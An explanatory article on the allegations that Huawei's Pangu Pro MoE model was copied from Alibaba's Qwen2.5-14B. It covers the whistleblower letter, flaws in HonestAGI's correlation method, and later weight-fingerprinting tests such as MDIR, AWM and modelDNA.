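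*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that some commenters outside Huawei also doubted the method, objecting on Chinese forums that standard deviations were not enough to show that models were similar. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July and had not immediately answered Reuters.

### The Qwen notices in Huawei's code

HonestAGI's post also cited the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue reported. To many readers, this looked like a notice that someone copying Qwen had forgotten to remove.

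The notice suggests that Huawei reused code from Qwen, which Huawei did not deny. It doesn't show where the weights came from, because the same code can run with weights of any origin. Anyone who reused the code in compliance with Apache 2.0 would have kept exactly this line. Hugging Face's model library has almost the same line at the top of its Qwen2 files, so model code adapted from those files would also contain it.

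### The anonymous letter

On 6 July someone describing themselves as a member of the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab posted a long letter on GitHub, *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"). To establish their identity, the author gave details of the lab's managers, internal project names and working weeks in Suzhou. Huawei declined to comment on the letter, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. The author did not answer inquiries from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a news digest, mentions a "former employee", but the author wrote as a current employee about to resign.

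The most detailed allegation concerns an earlier model, 135B V2, an internal version of Pangu with 135 billion parameters. According to the letter, another group in the lab presented it as an improvement on Huawei's previous 135B model, but had made it by adding layers to Qwen1.5-110B, widening the feed-forward blocks and continuing the training. The author's reasons were that the old model had 107 layers and the new one 82, that the spread of many parameters was almost the same as in Qwen1.5-110B, and that the code still used Qwen's class names. By contrast, the author swore that the team had trained 135B V3, which Huawei published as Pangu Ultra, from scratch.

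The letter contains less about Pangu Pro MoE. The author wrote that the group responsible had described it internally as an enlarged version of its own 7-billion-parameter model, but alleged that it came from Qwen2.5-14B. The author's reasons were that its test results had caught up with another Pangu model within days, and that engineers who adapted it to Huawei's systems knew where it came from. The author also repeated a story from colleagues that the group had deliberately trained on bad data to remove traces of Qwen. By this account, Huawei used enough computing on the continued training to have trained a model of that size from scratch.

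All this is unverified testimony. The letter's author said some of it came from colleagues, and withheld internal records for fear of being identified. Even if true, the claims about 135B V2 would show only that one group had done this before, not what it did with Pangu Pro MoE. The letter isn't independent confirmation of HonestAGI's result either, since its author had already seen the paper. The author thought the paper's analysis might not be strong enough, and was surprised that so much similarity had survived the training.

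The internal description raises the possibility, mostly overlooked in the public argument, that Huawei enlarged its own 7-billion-parameter model. In that case, Pangu Pro MoE would be a derived model and the technical report would be misleading, as the letter's author pointed out. Huawei's denial about other manufacturers' models would still be true.

### HonestAGI's authors and references

HonestAGI soon deleted its analysis from GitHub for unclear reasons, though The Decoder found an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. Reuters could not contact the group or find out who was behind it. The paper lists six authors under the name "Honest AGI Community", with one email address and no university or employer. zhangxinyue mentioned an unconfirmed claim that the author was a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

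Some of the paper's references appear to be invented. It attributes "The robustness of watermarks for large language models" to Kuditipudi and colleagues, but their paper from that year is titled *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). An entry under Sadasivan's name, "Can we trust your explanations?", does not match any known paper either. HonestAGI cites it on how paraphrasing defeats watermarks, which Sadasivan and colleagues covered in a well-known 2023 study with a different title. The preprint numbers for these two entries and a third end in consecutive digits, as placeholder numbers might.

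Such errors are typical of unchecked text written by a language model. They are a reason to distrust the paper's account of earlier research and to doubt how carefully the rest was done. They have little bearing on the correlations, because both models' weights were public and anyone could repeat the calculation without knowing who wrote the paper.

### Later developments at Huawei

News coverage still linked Pangu to the dispute in 2026. In March, Wang Yunhe, the director of Noah's Ark Lab, left after nearly nine years. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reported that he had founded an AI agent start-up, but gave no evidence that he left because of the dispute. *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (DIGITIMES, June 2026) described Huawei's attempt to restore Pangu's reputation.

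Huawei has since become more open about how it trains its models. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reported in September that the company had released pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning code for a later family of models. But even the code for Pangu Pro MoE would not show which weights Huawei started from.

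## Later tests of the Pangu claim and of the methods behind it, August 2025 to 2026

HonestAGI's case rested on an average correlation of 0.927 between the standard-deviation curves of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. The main objection is that smooth curves correlate easily, because neighbouring layers have similar spreads and so don't count as separate observations. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring layers is 0.9. By a standard approximation, the 48 layers are then worth only

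48 × (1 − 0.9²) / (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 5

independent observations. With 48 independent observations, chance would produce a correlation of 0.927 far less than once in a billion tries. With five, it would do so about once in 85.

### Scores for unrelated models

HonestAGI compared models from only a few companies. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) computed HonestAGI's score for 27 pairs of models from different developers. The median was 0.77, whereas HonestAGI had reported scores between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs. Five of the 27 pairs scored above 0.927.

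They also ran a later fingerprint from *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), which compares the attention matrices themselves after finding the best match between them. Its scores are close to 0 for unrelated models and 1 for a model and its fine-tune. The table shows the five high-scoring pairs and three others for comparison.

| Pair | Relationship | HonestAGI's score | AWM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B | different developers | 0.956 | 0.008 |
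| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | different developers | 0.952 | 0.006 |
| Yi-6B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B | different developers | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | different developers | 0.931 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, DeepSeek-LLM-7B | different developers | 0.928 | 0.005 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | two sizes in one series | 0.984 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, Mixtral-8x7B | dense model and MoE in one series | 0.986 | 0.667 |
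| Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version | model and fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The two Llama 2 models are the hardest case for HonestAGI to explain. They were trained with the same recipe and their attention matrices have almost nothing in common, yet their curves match better than Pangu's and Qwen's do. The pair that includes Mixtral has a far higher AWM score than any other pair in Chen and colleagues' same-series group, which suggests that Mistral AI reused some weights when it built the larger model.

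The 27 pairs come from only eight models, all much smaller than Pangu, and all five high scores involve Mistral or DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues also propose a score called Trace, which replaces the standard deviation of a matrix with the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the weights average about zero, as they usually do, this only multiplies the standard deviation by a constant, which doesn't change the correlation. The two scores should therefore nearly agree on attention matrices, but for Mistral and DeepSeek, Trace is 0.170 and HonestAGI's score is 0.928. Trace also covers three feed-forward matrices, but these would explain the gap only if their correlations averaged about −0.84. Chen and colleagues may have computed the two scores differently in some other respect. Until someone recomputes the scores with HonestAGI's own procedure, the five high scores are a serious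 warning but don't provide a reliable false-positive rate.

### HonestAGI's method on LeaFBench

The best evidence for HonestAGI's method comes from LeaFBench, a benchmark that Shao, Li and colleagues built in *SoK* (2025) to compare fingerprinting methods. Zhang and Goldstein reported in February 2026 that HonestAGI's method, which they label PDF, classified 99.6 percent of the benchmark's pairs correctly. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it detected 99.2 percent of related pairs, compared with 94.3 percent for HuRef, an older weight fingerprint, and 63.4 percent for REEF, which compares the models' internal activity on the same inputs.

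LeaFBench contains 149 model instances built on seven base models, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Some differ from their base only in the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or an attached document search. Neither changes the weights, so any comparison of weights should match these instances to their base. Zhang and Goldstein point out that the benchmark lacks pruned models (those with parts removed), upscaled models, very small and very large models, and designs other than transformers. Pangu's alleged derivation, from a 14-billion-parameter dense model to a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts, is closest to the missing upscaled models.

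The LeaFBench result is compatible with high scores for unrelated pairs. All 20 derived models in Chen and colleagues' experiments scored at least 0.997 against their parents on HonestAGI's measure. A threshold of 0.99 would separate them from every unrelated pair, and would also classify Pangu as unrelated. This doesn't clear Huawei, because an upcycled model with trillions of tokens of further training might well score lower than an ordinary fine-tune. But success on LeaFBench with models that score near 1 is little help in interpreting Pangu's score of 0.927.

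### Matching the embedding matrices

In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang published a stronger test, Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction (MDIR), which compares the weights themselves. It uses the embedding matrix, which in both Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B gives each token a vector of 5,120 numbers. Each position in the vector is called a channel.

What each channel represents depends on the model's random starting weights. Two models trained separately may both learn that "cat" is close to "dog", but they will spread that information over their channels differently, as if one model's vector space had been rotated relative to the other's. A derived model starts with its parent's channels, and further training is unlikely to rotate them, because rotating all the weights consistently doesn't change the model's output and so can't improve it.

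The test has four steps.

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and keep only their rows of the two embedding matrices.
2. Find the rotation that best maps one set of rows onto the other. (Strictly, it is an orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection.)
3. Find the permutation, or reordering of the channels, that is closest to this rotation. Add up the entries of the rotation matrix that the permutation selects, one for each channel. The sum is called the trace. With n channels it can reach n, which would mean that the rotation is nothing but a reordering.
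4. Calculate how likely a random rotation would be to give a trace t at least this large:

   p ≤ n! × exp(−t²/2)

The exponential term is the probability for a single permutation chosen in advance. The factor n! is the number of possible permutations, and it corrects for having picked the best of them. For n = 5,120, the natural logarithm of n! is about 38,615, so the trace must exceed √(2 × 38,615), or about 278, before the bound falls below 1. A trace of 280 would already be highly significant.

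For Pangu and Qwen, the shared tokens numbered 101,486, about two thirds of each vocabulary, and the trace was 3,862. That gives

ln p ≤ 38,615 − 3,862²/2 = 38,615 − 7,457,522 = −7,418,907,

or p ≤ 10^(−3,222,000), to the nearest thousand in the exponent. Zhang's own figure, 10^(−3,222,373), differs slightly because he worked with an unrounded trace. He concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

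The trace is 75 percent of its maximum, so the match extends across the vectors as a whole and could not come from a few coincidentally similar channels. This is much more specific evidence than two similar curves, because similar training practices would not make one company's channels line up with another's.

### Assumptions behind the result

The formula assumes that for unrelated models every rotation is equally likely. Zhang and Goldstein derive this for idealised training, with infinitely precise arithmetic and an optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) that treats all directions alike. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, doesn't quite treat all directions alike because it adjusts each weight separately. It could make a few channels unusually large in every model, and the search over permutations would then pair them up. But that would add little to the trace, which for Pangu is nearly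 14 times the level needed for significance. A rounding error of one unit in the trace would change the exponent by about 1,700, which would also make no practical difference given that margin.

Zhang and Goldstein also tested the assumption by training four small models of 291 million parameters, using every combination of two random seeds (which determine the starting weights) and two sets of training data. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when their data differed. Models with different seeds showed no significant match even when trained on the same data, although their attention matrices developed some similar patterns. HonestAGI had no such control. The models were tiny compared with Pangu, but results from full-sized models agree. On LeaFBench, MDIR classified every pair correctly, and any threshold between 0.001 and 10^(−125,105) gave the same result. In a further comparison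 of 25 models, it found all the known relationships, including those of two mixture-of-experts models that Alibaba had upcycled from dense models.

Pangu's different tokenizer, which fits awkwardly with the claim of copying, is less of an obstacle than it seems. Zhang and Goldstein took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its tokenizer, set all its embeddings to zero and continued training. The other weights pulled the new embeddings back into the old arrangement:

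| Further training, billions of tokens | Trace (maximum 896) | Channels matched correctly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | 110 | not significant |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 828 | 10^(−4,750) |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 896 | 10^(−11,813) |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 896 | 10^(−20,806) |

So even if Huawei had discarded Qwen's embeddings entirely, the test could still have detected the other inherited weights. Conversely, a developer could copy only the embedding matrix and start every other part from random numbers, and the embeddings might still match. The embedding result on its own therefore shows that some weights came from a shared source, but not how many. To settle that, MDIR can also compare the attention and feed-forward matrices.

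Two rival companies are unlikely to have shared a random seed, and a shared seed is even less likely to explain the match here because the models have different vocabularies, so the same random numbers would probably have gone to different tokens. If Huawei had enlarged its own 7-billion-parameter model, that would not explain the match either, unless the smaller model was related to Qwen.

The p-value measures only how likely unrelated starting weights would be to match this well. It does not include the chance that an investigator loaded the wrong file or made a programming error, which is far greater than 10^(−3,222,000). Repeating the calculation independently, which requires only public weights and modest hardware, would therefore add more confidence than an even smaller p-value.

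Like simpler similarity scores, MDIR cannot identify who copied whom. The release dates indicate the direction, since Qwen2.5-14B came out nine months before Pangu Pro MoE. If the developers had privately exchanged weights before either release, the copying could in theory have gone the other way, but there is no public evidence of such an exchange. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that the method struggles to arrange several related models into a family tree, so it does not establish whether Pangu's weights came directly from Qwen2.5-14B or through another model descended from it.

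The February 2026 version of the paper is more cautious about Pangu than Zhang was in August. It lists Pangu under "Models of unclear origin" and describes MDIR as "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity".

### Verdicts that allow for doubt

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool, modelDNA, on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. They cite the Pangu dispute as one of their reasons for building it. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's files and combines four kinds of evidence:

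- standard-deviation curves like HonestAGI's
- small components such as biases
- direct comparison of sampled weights
- singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions

A statistical model converts these into a probability. The tool reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive between 0.50 and 0.90. If it can't compute one kind of evidence, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing data doesn't count as a sign of copying.

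modelDNA identified the correct parent of all 13 derived models and did not flag any of the 107 unrelated pairs as related. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. With no errors in 107 pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3 percent, even if the pairs are treated as independent. The test set also contained no upcycled model. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities on artificial models and warn against reading much into their exact values. They also use HonestAGI's range of 0.3 to 0.7 as a reference for unrelated models, which looks too low if Chen and colleagues' scores are right.

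In a larger test, Zeng et al. tried AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs included models derived by upcycling, and AWM classified every pair correctly. It takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

Bin Adil and Aamir did not test Huawei's Pangu, and neither did Chen and colleagues. Pangu's attention matrices have the same dimensions as those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, so modelDNA's direct comparison should be possible. That comparison would help show whether the two models share more than embeddings.

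### What a comparison of weights can miss

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs of its own model R1. Chen and colleagues found a Trace score of 0.999 between the distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That score shows the Qwen ancestry, but a comparison with R1's weights would not show that R1's outputs were used in training. For that, investigators need evidence of the model's behaviour, like the responses to unpublished bamboo-slip images in the Llama3-V case.

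A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can also transform the weights in ways that preserve its output but defeat some fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir use several kinds of evidence partly because a disguise that lowers one score may leave another high, and that mismatch is itself suspicious. They don't claim to detect a determined adversary who has the resources for extensive retraining. Zhang and Goldstein likewise warn that a failure to match the embeddings does not rule out a shared origin.

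Crude disguises are less effective. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B. The trace stayed above 99 percent of its maximum, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.1 to 26.0 percent, about what guessing would achieve.
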